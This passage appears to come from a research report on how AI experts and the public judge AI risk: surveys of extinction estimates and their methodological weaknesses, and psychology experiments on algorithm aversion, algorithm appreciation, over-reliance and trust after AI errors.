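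The study would need a probability sample with many non-users, and some scenarios that cast the participant as an outsider, such as an author whose book a company used without permission. It would also need many more people in each group than the 20 or so who saw each version of a scenario in Li and colleagues' survey. If 3% of people named data collection unprompted and the label raised this to 8%, researchers would need about 325 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

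## How experts judge AI risk, and where they differ from the public

AI researchers know far more than most people about how companies gather training data and why chatbots invent facts, but results vary so widely between surveys of researchers that it is hard to use their opinions as a standard for checking the public's. Someone could quote one survey to show that researchers fear human extinction and another to show that hardly any of them do. Much of this variation arises because the surveys put different questions to different people.

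### The 5% figure

The most quoted number comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that first surveyed AI researchers in 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the results.

Nearly all respondents answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that such machines will exist one day and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Respondents gave this outcome a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%.

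Each respondent also got one of three questions, assigned at random, about the chance of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% when the question asked about future AI advances in general, and also 5% when it added a limit of 100 years. The median was 10% when the question asked only about cases where humans fail to control advanced AI. But losing control is just one of the ways AI advances could lead to that outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Because the assignment was random, the difference probably came from the wording.

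The researchers also disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show. On the general version of the question, the mean was 16.2%, over three times the median, because some people gave very high numbers. Yet 68% of all respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and almost half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

These answers are three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its methods *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in June 2026, and it does not seem to have published them since.

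### Did the questions presuppose the danger?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined a 2023 invitation to take AI Impacts' survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some ask people to assume that a machine better than humans at everything will be built. Not every researcher accepts that assumption, and once it is made, almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who took part and regretted it, complains that the survey gives no mechanism by which humanity would die out. Critics also point to AI Impacts' funding from groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned on existential risk from AI.

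Dietterich is right that the question on long-run outcomes assumes high-level machine intelligence will exist. Someone who gives it a 10% chance of ever existing, and a 5% chance of ending in disaster if it does, believes the overall risk is 0.5% but would answer 5%. However, the three extinction questions don't make that assumption, and their medians are just as high or higher. They may still presuppose the danger to some extent, because being asked for the probability of extinction suggests that somebody takes it seriously, and few scientists like to write zero.

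Grace, who leads the survey, has mostly responded to criticism about who took part. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts offered respondents $50. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit because it asked about extinction.

People may still have stayed away from the start, as Dietterich did. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the results, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano worked out how much this could matter. Suppose that 40% of respondents put at least 10% on extinction or something similar, and that such people are three times as likely as others to reply. Their true share of the field, *p*, then satisfies

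3*p* / (3*p* + 1 − *p*) = 0.4,

which makes *p* about 18%, less than half the reported figure. The same assumption would shrink the 58% who gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome to about 32%, and the famous median would fall below 5%.

AI Impacts has a good reply to the objection that people worried about extinction were more likely to take the survey. It looked separately at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are very unlikely to have taken part because they worried about extinction, and their median estimate was also 5%.

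People who could barely remember considering the question gave the same median as everyone else, which is better evidence that the sample is representative than that 5% is a considered estimate. A numerate person may write 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Grace doubts this, because someone who meant one in a million would type 0 or 1, and because those who had thought hard about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures. But in a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, one group read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their extinction estimates were nearly a million times lower than other participants'. Grace knows of no other study with this effect, and AI researchers might not show it, but nobody seems to have tested them.

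### One worry instead of a probability

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" instead of asking for probabilities. The paper came out in March 2026, but the answers date from June and July 2024. The team, at University College London, invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers, kept 4,260 completed surveys and received 3,718 answers to the open question. They sorted these answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three categories to each.

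No single worry dominated. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, which O'Donovan and colleagues call a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative dangers.

The finding by O'Donovan and colleagues corrects the AI Impacts result less than they suggest, because a share of people can't contradict a probability. If every researcher put the chance of extinction at 5% but worried more about deepfakes, AI Impacts would report 5% and O'Donovan and colleagues would report zero. Their category is also narrow. It excludes worries about alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%), and adding these would raise the total to as much as 12%. Karanam, who did most of the coding, similarly notes in *Are AI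 researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a larger group worried about controlling future AI.

The two surveys agree on a good deal. AI Impacts also asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals came seventh when ranked by extreme concern. Researchers apparently worry more about false information, such as deepfakes, even when they think extinction is a real possibility.

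Most people invited to either survey did not respond. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but this includes everyone who started the survey. The rate is about 4% if only the responses they kept are counted, compared with 15% for AI Impacts. O'Donovan's team did not pay participants, and they acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer.

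### Who counts as an expert

Results can also vary widely depending on who is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which superforecasters, people chosen for their record of predicting events correctly, gave a median probability of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. A February 2026 survey of 59 AI safety leaders found a median of 25%. Many of them presumably chose that work because they thought the danger was serious, so their median partly reflects who goes into AI safety.

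Event audiences can give even higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people attending an event at Harvard, which used a version of AI Impacts' general question. Their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band. The organisers had added a condition about AI development being "unimpeded" and offered bands instead of letting people write in a number, but the estimates were probably higher mainly because the attendees had chosen to come.

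Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts' sample, though broad, left out the main AI ethics conferences. Researchers who attend those conferences might have given different answers about bias, and perhaps about extinction.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, although the interviews were about that subject. Academics were more sceptical than staff at the leading companies that this automation would lead to explosive growth.

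*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and then reconsider. The experts picked the three risks that most concerned them from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of them, only about twice the 12.5% expected from random picking. Over-reliance and unsafe use ranked eighth for concern but twentieth for severity, which only people with expertise in a given risk had rated. Over-reliance may look worse to those who don't study it, or the experts may have considered something that the severity scale missed.

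The Forecasting Research Institute questions the same panel repeatedly to see whether people change their minds. One-off surveys can't show this because each round reaches different people. *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and 28% to slow progress, though one reader disputed this summary of the answers.

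In the panel's eighth wave, in spring 2026, participants forecast the length of software tasks AI could complete with 80% success, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. People who expect AI's capabilities to grow faster don't necessarily expect more danger. The superforecasters here expected the fastest progress, while those in the 2022 study gave the lowest chance of extinction.

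Expert opinion may have grown more cautious since the large surveys. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions differ too much to measure a trend, but a shift towards caution is plausible.

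### Where experts and the public agree

In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) at Pew asked experts and the public the same questions at about the same time, so that their answers could be compared. They surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 experts between August and October. The experts had written for or presented at one of 21 conferences, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. Only the public sample is a probability sample. There is no census of AI experts to weight the expert sample by, so it represents only those who replied.

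| Opinion | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will be good for how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
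| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |

Experts and the public have nearly the same views on inaccurate information and bias, and only about one in ten people in each group thinks AI will be good for elections. They differ most on whether AI will benefit them personally. Among experts, 76% expect it to, compared with 24% of the public.

O'Donovan and colleagues found much the same when they compared the researchers they surveyed with a 2023 official survey of the British public. Both groups chose disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime as the top three harms. But 36% of the public thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries, although those based in Britain gave similar answers to the full group.

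Bao and colleagues sorted 2,352 AI scientists, and members of the public, by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. About 41% of the scientists saw both as high, compared with 21% of the public. Expertise therefore doesn't seem to make people dismiss AI's harms, but experts believe much more strongly in its benefits.

### How each group weighs risk against benefit

Brauner and colleagues studied how people combine risk and benefit into an overall opinion of AI. They recruited 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, and gave each person 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. The statements ranged from "promotes innovation" to "considers humans as a threat". Participants rated each one on six-point scales for likelihood, risk to themselves, benefit and overall value. On average, the experts thought the developments were more likely, less risky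 and more useful than the public did, and viewed them more positively overall.

The team then ran a regression, a calculation that finds the weights that best predict one rating from others:

value = *a* + *b* × benefit − *c* × risk.

The public's weight on risk (*c*) was about half its weight on benefit (*b*), and the experts' was about a third. These figures come from the December 2024 preprint. *AI and Society* published a later version in 2026.

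Some invented ratings for the statement that AI "promotes innovation" show what the weights do. Suppose the average member of the public and the average expert both place its benefit one point above the middle of the scale and its risk two points above. Set *a* to 0 and *b* to 1 for both groups, which keeps the sums simple. The predicted values are

public: 1 − (1/2 × 2) = 0

experts: 1 − (1/3 × 2) = 0.33.

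Both groups see the same facts, but the public is neutral and the experts are mildly in favour. If the experts also rate the risk one point above the middle instead of two, their value rises to 1 − (1/3 × 1) = 0.67. Half of the gap in this example then comes from how the experts weigh risk and half from how much risk they see. Informing the public about the technology's safety record could at best close the half that comes from seeing different amounts of risk.

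In the regression, benefit had more weight than risk for both groups, which is surprising given how negative the polls are. But the regression can't establish that anyone weighed the two. If the affect heuristic is right, someone who likes an idea will rate it as both useful and safe, and the regression will still assign a weight to each. The experts' placing of any single statement is also rough, because 119 experts rated 15 statements each, which gave each statement about 25 expert ratings on average, compared with about 235 from the public.

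### Possible reasons for the gap

In AI Impacts' survey, 55% of researchers said that people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". But if ignorance were the main cause of the gap between experts and the public, experts should be calmer about every risk. Instead, they were slightly more worried than the public about inaccurate information and far more likely to expect job losses among truck drivers. Knowledge may explain the difference over truck drivers, since experts probably follow the progress of driverless vehicles more closely, but it explains the other differences poorly. Brauner and colleagues cite one study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in AI, and another in which familiarity was associated with more trust.

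Self-selection fits the pattern better. People who think a technology is useless rarely spend a career on it, which would explain why almost no researchers deny its benefits while many share the public's worries. The same process could explain the high risk estimates of AI safety leaders, a differently selected group from the same field. Existing surveys can't test this properly because they reach people only after they have chosen a subject. A proper test would have to record students' views before that choice and follow them for years.

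Company salaries can't account for most of experts' optimism about AI, although money is the first explanation sceptics offer. Of the researchers sampled by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% worked at universities or research organisations, and the sample as a whole was overwhelmingly positive about AI. Money may still explain some of the optimism, because researchers at firms were likelier to say that the public worries too much. Similarly, in Pew's survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Academics also have interests of their own, such as grants and students, in a field that attracts so much investment.

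Some AI company employees also warn about the technology's dangers despite their financial interest in it. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September 2026, a senior Anthropic researcher publicly put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Warnings about AI's power can also advertise it, but slowing development could cost the industry money, which makes the request for pacing tools harder to dismiss as advertising.

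Gender accounts for a small but measurable part of the gap between experts and the public. Among Pew's experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country. The overall figure was 56%, so about three-quarters of the experts must have been men. If half had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50%, and the 39-point gap with the public would have shrunk by about a sixth. Female experts were also more positive than men in the general public (22%). These figures don't explain why the gender gap is so much wider among experts. O'Donovan and colleagues found that women were twice as likely as men to name bias as their main worry (8% against 4%), so some women may be thinking of harms that affect women more often.

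The last possible explanation is that experts and the public interpret the questions differently. Pew's 50-point gap on jobs concerns "how people do their jobs", which a researcher may take to mean better tools and a cashier may take to mean being replaced. When Pew asked about the number of jobs, the gap was 25 points. "Risk" can also mean risk to oneself or to society. Brauner and colleagues analysed risk to the participant personally, and a professor has less to fear from software that answers telephones than a call-centre worker does. They had also asked about risk to society, but left it out because the answers followed those on personal risk so closely. Either participants associate the two risks or they did not notice the distinction.

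Of these explanations, self-selection and different readings of the question seem to deserve the most weight, because they can explain why experts and the public differ widely on benefits but only slightly on many harms. Neither explanation implies that one group is mistaken, since an expert who expects to gain from AI and a cashier who expects to lose from it may both be right.

### Why expert opinion does not measure the true risk

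Researchers' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction can't be checked against past cases, as engineers' estimates of bridge failure can. So nobody can tell whether researchers who say 5% are better judges than those who say 0.1% or 50%. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research who may lack skill in forecasting, and warn against treating the answers as a reliable guide to the truth.

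The answers are also inconsistent in some basic ways. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but the same chance at every occupation only by 2116, although occupations are made up of tasks. On the question about tasks, respondents who named a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for tasks moved 13 years earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether respondents had learned something or were following an old habit of placing human-level AI some 15 to 25 years ahead. The 2023 survey's forecast of 2047 was 24 years ahead, which is within that range.

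Averaging thousands of guesses cancels out errors only when people err in different directions for different reasons. AI researchers read the same papers, go to the same conferences and hear the same arguments about extinction, so they may share errors that averaging can't remove. Surveying more of them would give a more precise estimate of what they believe, but not necessarily of the danger itself.

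Researchers' opinions are still useful evidence. Surveys show that more than a few researchers take extinction seriously, and if almost none did, the public would have some reason to worry less. Researchers also know things about particular failures that outsiders can't easily see, such as how a model behaves on data unlike its training data. But for failures that happen often, direct evidence is better than anyone's opinion. A hospital can learn more about how often a system recommends the wrong dose by testing it on thousands of past cases than by polling the people who built it.

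## Experiments on how people react when AI makes a mistake

Polls and expert surveys record what people think about AI in general. Psychologists have also run experiments in which people see a particular system make mistakes, then recorded whether they kept using it. The two best-known results seem to contradict each other. In one, people abandon a computer model that forecasts better than they do, while in the other, they take a computer's advice more readily than a person's.

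### Algorithm aversion

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast real outcomes and then bet on a forecaster. In the first of five studies, 361 participants played business school admissions officers. They read a few facts about past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how each had ranked among classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

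Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the correct answers. Another made 15 forecasts themselves and learned how those had turned out. A third saw both sets of results, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would decide a bonus of up to $10.

The largest of the studies used a different task, ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers. The model was off by about four places on average and the participants by about eight. *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the data, gives the exact choices of the 1,036 people who placed a bet:

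| What participants had seen | Bet on the model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither forecaster | 145 of 267 | 54% |
| Their own forecasts | 157 of 261 | 60% |
| The model's forecasts | 111 of 253 | 44% |
| Both | 106 of 255 | 42% |

Seeing the model perform reduced the share who bet on it from 57% to 43%. Seeing their own larger mistakes did not make people less willing to bet on themselves. The last row is the most striking, because most of these participants had just seen the model outperform them. (Across all five studies, the model outperformed 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts.) Those who bet on themselves earned an average of 30 cents, when the model's forecasts would have earned them 49.

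People lost confidence in the model partly because they had expected far too much of it. Participants who had not seen any results thought the model would place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed only six. Someone who expected 30 has good reason to think less of the model after seeing six. But participants also overestimated themselves, expecting to get 17 states right when they actually got two, and their confidence in themselves barely changed after they saw the results.

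Seeing a model make a mistake does make people less willing to rely on it, but the effect is smaller than its reputation suggests. More than four in ten people still bet on the model after seeing it err, and Dietvorst and colleagues ran the large study partly because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results. They never claimed that people dislike algorithms in general, and a slight majority of their control group preferred the model.

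Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) offer one reason why people forgive themselves more easily. In seven preregistered studies, they found that consumers avoid algorithms that err because they assume that algorithms, unlike people, cannot learn from mistakes. Telling consumers that an algorithm does learn reduced the aversion. Reich and colleagues say this assumption is often wrong, but it was correct for the model that ranked the states, which did not change between forecasts. The participants were wrong about their own ability to improve enough to catch up with the model.

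### A small amount of control

In the law review article *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) list a desire for agency among the causes of people's aversion to algorithms. If they are right, people should accept an imperfect algorithm more readily when they have some say in the result.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would use a model they knew made errors. The model predicted students' percentile ranks on a maths test, and the researchers told participants that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to choose between the model's unaltered forecasts and their own, 32% chose the model's. When they could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose the model's.

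A second study with 816 people reduced the permitted adjustment:

| Adjustment allowed | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |

Letting people adjust the model's forecasts by up to two percentiles made them nearly as willing to use it as letting them adjust by ten, though two is small compared with the model's error of 17.5. Those allowed two percentiles moved the forecasts by only 1.3 on average. They seem to have wanted some control without caring much how much they could change. They also forecast more accurately than the people who could change nothing, because more of them used the model.

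Two details complicate the lesson for designers. In a supplementary study, people also preferred another participant's forecasts when they could adjust them, so the wish for control may have little to do with algorithms. The model also forecast better than the participants, so anything that increased its use improved the results. Allowing token adjustments would presumably make people just as willing to use a bad model, so designers could use it to overcome justified suspicion of a product.

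### Algorithm appreciation

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people identical advice and changed only the label. In their first experiment, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received an estimate of 163 pounds as advice, and guessed again. Half read that the estimate came from an algorithm, and half read that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm only averaged those guesses.

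The measure was *weight on advice*, the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

Someone who is advised that the answer is 163 pounds and changes their guess from 150 to 156 has moved 6 of the 13 pounds toward the advice, or 46%. On average, people moved 45% of the way when the advice came from an algorithm and 30% when it came from other people. The two averages are 0.42 standard deviations apart (*Cohen's d* = 0.42), so a random person from the algorithm group would follow the advice more closely than a random person from the other group about 62% of the time.

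People also preferred advice from an algorithm when forecasting pop chart positions and predicting whom a stranger would find attractive. In the attraction experiment, they favoured the algorithm by 11 or 12 percentage points, whereas 119 researchers who study judgement had predicted that they would favour human advice by 14.

People who show "appreciation" for an algorithm can still rely on it far too little. In a further experiment, participants learned that the algorithm had averaged 314 people's guesses, while the human advice came from one randomly chosen person. They preferred the algorithm's advice but moved only 34% of the way to its answer, when the best policy was to adopt it outright.

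### Why the two results differ

Logg and colleagues' experiments differ most obviously from *Algorithm Aversion* in that nobody saw the algorithm make a mistake. Participants in *Algorithm Aversion* were also willing to use the model until they saw its results, so the two sets of findings largely agree on how people treat an algorithm before they see how it performs.

People are also less likely to choose an algorithm when the alternative is their own judgement. Using the airline task, Logg and colleagues found that 88% of people chose the algorithm when the alternative was another participant, compared with 66% of those who chose between the algorithm and themselves. Some of what looks like distrust of machines is therefore overconfidence in one's own judgement.

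Expertise makes this worse. Logg and colleagues gave four estimation and forecasting tasks to 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public. The professionals largely ignored advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from people. When it came from an algorithm, they were less accurate than the public, even though two of the questions were from their own field. The groups differed in other ways too (67 of the 70 professionals were men), so expertise may not account for all of the difference. Still, a hospital or an army that adopts AI has to persuade expert users like these.

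The format of the choice may matter as much as any of these. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people for an all-or-nothing bet, while Logg and colleagues mostly let them blend the advice with their own view. In *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?*, a preregistered study, Schultze and Darrah tried to produce aversion in the blending format under what they considered ideal conditions, but found appreciation instead. Their result has so far been published only as a conference abstract, but it counts against the simple account that one visible error is enough to turn people away. Perhaps people have less need to reject an algorithm's advice when they can follow it in part.

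### What the meta-analyses add

Two meta-analyses published in 2025 each combine hundreds of comparisons between AI and humans. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) covers 440 effects from 76,142 people and finds an average of d = −0.21, a mild preference for humans. The effects vary widely. The 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect in a new study would fall, runs from −1.20 to 0.78. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about a third of them favour AI. The paper attributes much of the preference for humans to context and research methods, and describes it as changing quickly.

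The other meta-analysis, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, published in *Psychological Bulletin*, examines when people favour AI and when they favour humans. It pools 442 effects from 82,078 people. People favoured AI (d = 0.27) when they saw it as more capable than humans at the task and saw no need to tailor the decision to an individual. If either condition was missing, they favoured humans (d = −0.50). National Law Review's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No* (2025) contrasts forecasting stock trends, where people readily turn to AI, with diagnosing skin cancer, where a patient may want a human doctor even if the AI is more accurate.

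The rule is plausible and fits the weight-guessing task well. It fits Logg and colleagues' attraction experiment less well, since few decisions seem more personal than whom someone would like to have dinner with. Both meta-analyses also mostly address how people feel about AI in general, rather than how their feelings change after a mistake. On the same scale, the fall from 57% to 43% in the airline study corresponds to a d of about −0.3. That is close in size to the general preferences in the meta-analyses, so an error can plausibly reverse someone's preference.

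Algorithm appreciation seems to extend to language models. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions by text with either a language model or another participant. They followed the model's advice 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. A good track record also helped the model more than it helped the human. However, the human advisers were not experts, so the experiment does not show whether a patient would side with a chatbot against a doctor.

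### Does the kind of mistake matter?

Modern AI systems fail at some tasks people find easy and succeed at some people find hard. Researchers call this unevenness the "jagged frontier". One might expect mistakes on easy tasks to damage trust more than mistakes on hard ones, because a system that cannot draw three connected boxes seems unlikely to draw seven.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how an AI's errors on easy and hard tasks affect people's reliance on it. They showed 577 American adults a tool that turns written instructions into diagrams. Participants watched it attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it produced the right diagram. The rules made it sensible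 to bid what the chance was worth to them.

| Failures seen, out of ten | Average bid |
|---|---|
| One | 27 cents |
| Three | 24 cents |
| Five | 21 cents |

As expected, more errors lowered the bids, but only by about a fifth, from 27 cents to 21. The success rate participants had watched fell from 90% to 50%, a fivefold increase in errors. For someone who cares only about the average payoff, a bid of 27 cents implies a 54% chance of success and a bid of 21 cents implies 42%. Participants had to write their own instructions, which probably explains some of their caution about the better tool.

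Participants bid an average of 23 cents after the AI failed at easy tasks and 25 cents after it failed at hard ones, a difference that chance could explain. Earlier studies had found that people think a system is less accurate after it fails at something easy. Anthis and colleagues saw a small effect of that kind in what participants expected of AI, but it didn't clearly affect what they would pay. One possible reason is that the pattern of errors was easy to learn. A user who notices that a tool fails only on simple diagrams can draw those by hand. Real systems seldom fail so predictably, and Anthis and colleagues suggest testing error patterns that are harder to learn.

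Other experiments have varied the timing and form of mistakes. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust and the Impact of First Impressions with Intelligent Systems* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) found that early errors caused a lasting loss of trust among people who knew the subject. Novices over-relied on the system because they could not recognise its errors.

Designers of warning systems have to trade false alarms against missed dangers. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) describes an experiment in which 32 students steered a moving target while an automated aid watched gauges for them. An aid prone to false alarms hurt their performance more than one prone to misses. Misses mainly made students check the gauges when the aid was silent. False alarms did that too, and also slowed their responses when it sounded. This gives designers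 a reason to make alarms less sensitive, but doing so is dangerous when a miss can kill someone.

Confident mistakes appear to do more harm than hedged ones. Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, used a betting game in which an AI system gave a confidence level with each answer. A few confidently wrong answers damaged trust, which recovered very slowly. Hedging can prevent some of the harm. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person expression of doubt, participants agreed with it less and got more questions right. The impersonal "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Hedges help only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right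 ones.

### One system's failure and the reputation of others

An AI's mistake can also affect how people judge systems that had nothing to do with it. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 people on government uses of AI, such as allocating benefits. Participants learned that an algorithm or a human official had failed, and then judged a different algorithm or a different official. They generalised the failure from one algorithm to another more than from one official to another.

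Longoni and colleagues attribute this to people seeing algorithms as much alike and officials as different from one another. People therefore infer little about other officials from one who is careless, but generalise from one algorithm to others. This differs from algorithm aversion, because people could generalise this way without disliking algorithms. It also offers an explanation for how alarm spreads from one company to its rivals, as the social amplification framework describes.

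Whether people overgeneralise from an AI failure depends on how similar the systems are. If two states buy benefits software from different suppliers who share no code, the failure of one system is weak evidence about the other. But many AI products run on the same few language models, and a flaw in one model can appear in every product built on it. A person who hears that one chatbot invented a court case and becomes wary of another is therefore reasoning quite well. The same inference is weaker for human officials, because their decisions don't come from a shared model.

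### Blame when a person and a machine both err

People are not always harder on machines than on humans. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad and colleagues, 2020), participants read about hypothetical crashes in which a car had killed a pedestrian. A main driver and a backup driver shared control, and either could be a human or a machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more.

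When only the human or only the machine had made an error, participants put more blame on the one that had made it. When both had made errors, participants blamed the machine less than the human. Both made errors in the Tempe crash, in which the software misread a pedestrian and the operator was watching her phone. Awad and colleagues worry that the public will react too weakly to defective automation. If juries set the standard for automated cars case by case, they may keep finding the human at fault, and manufacturers would feel less pressure to fix the software. The researchers suggest that national safety laws may be needed instead.

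This is consistent with algorithm aversion, since someone could refuse to ride in the car again and still hold the driver responsible for the death. People betting on next month's forecasts are judging who will be more accurate, whereas people assigning blame are judging who should have known better, which they may hesitate to say of software.

### Over-reliance

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided each participant to a meeting room, and it guided half of them badly. Then smoke filled the corridor, a fire alarm went off, and the robot pointed towards an exit. All 26 participants followed it, including those it had guided badly a few minutes earlier. In small follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave by the door they had come in through.

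People who had seen the robot fail still followed it, the opposite of what algorithm aversion would predict. But they had seconds to decide and no other adviser, and a robot standing in a smoky corridor may well have looked like emergency equipment. They may also have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger.

The experiments by Jones and colleagues come closer to everyday use of AI. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers, and then discussed five of them with a language model before answering again. The model always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others.

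When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38%, which Jones and colleagues treat as no real difference. Participants could not tell the two models apart. This is a severe failure, because each question had only two answers, so anyone who noticed that a model was always wrong could have picked the other answer and been right every time.

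Trust in the model was high from the first conversations and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. Flattering the participant was the tactic most closely associated with success. The consent form in the first experiment had warned that the study involved some deception, which might have been expected to put people on guard.

A human-like design can also make some people less wary of a chatbot's advice. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, 1,256 people used versions of a financial adviser chatbot that varied in how human-like they were. Participants who knew little about finance tended to rate the chatbot as more competent and its recommendations as less risky when it seemed more human, while those who knew more tended to see more risk. The experiment measured impressions of advice and did not include errors, but it suggests that a human-like manner reassures the people least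 able to spot a bad recommendation.

Even when people notice errors, their behaviour may change less than their opinions. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies of AI advice, only one of which deliberately introduced errors. In that study, people's trust ratings fell by more than their reliance did, but a single experiment is weak evidence for a general rule.

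### How both errors can be true

One person can show both aversion and over-reliance on the same day. Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions with two options each and gets 80 right. A user who can't tell which answers are wrong follows the system three-quarters of the time, accepting 60 of the 80 correct answers and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. The 20 correct answers rejected are cases of under-reliance, and the 15 wrong answers accepted are cases of over-reliance. The user scores 65 (the 60 correct answers accepted plus the five wrong ones rejected), while the system alone would have scored 80.

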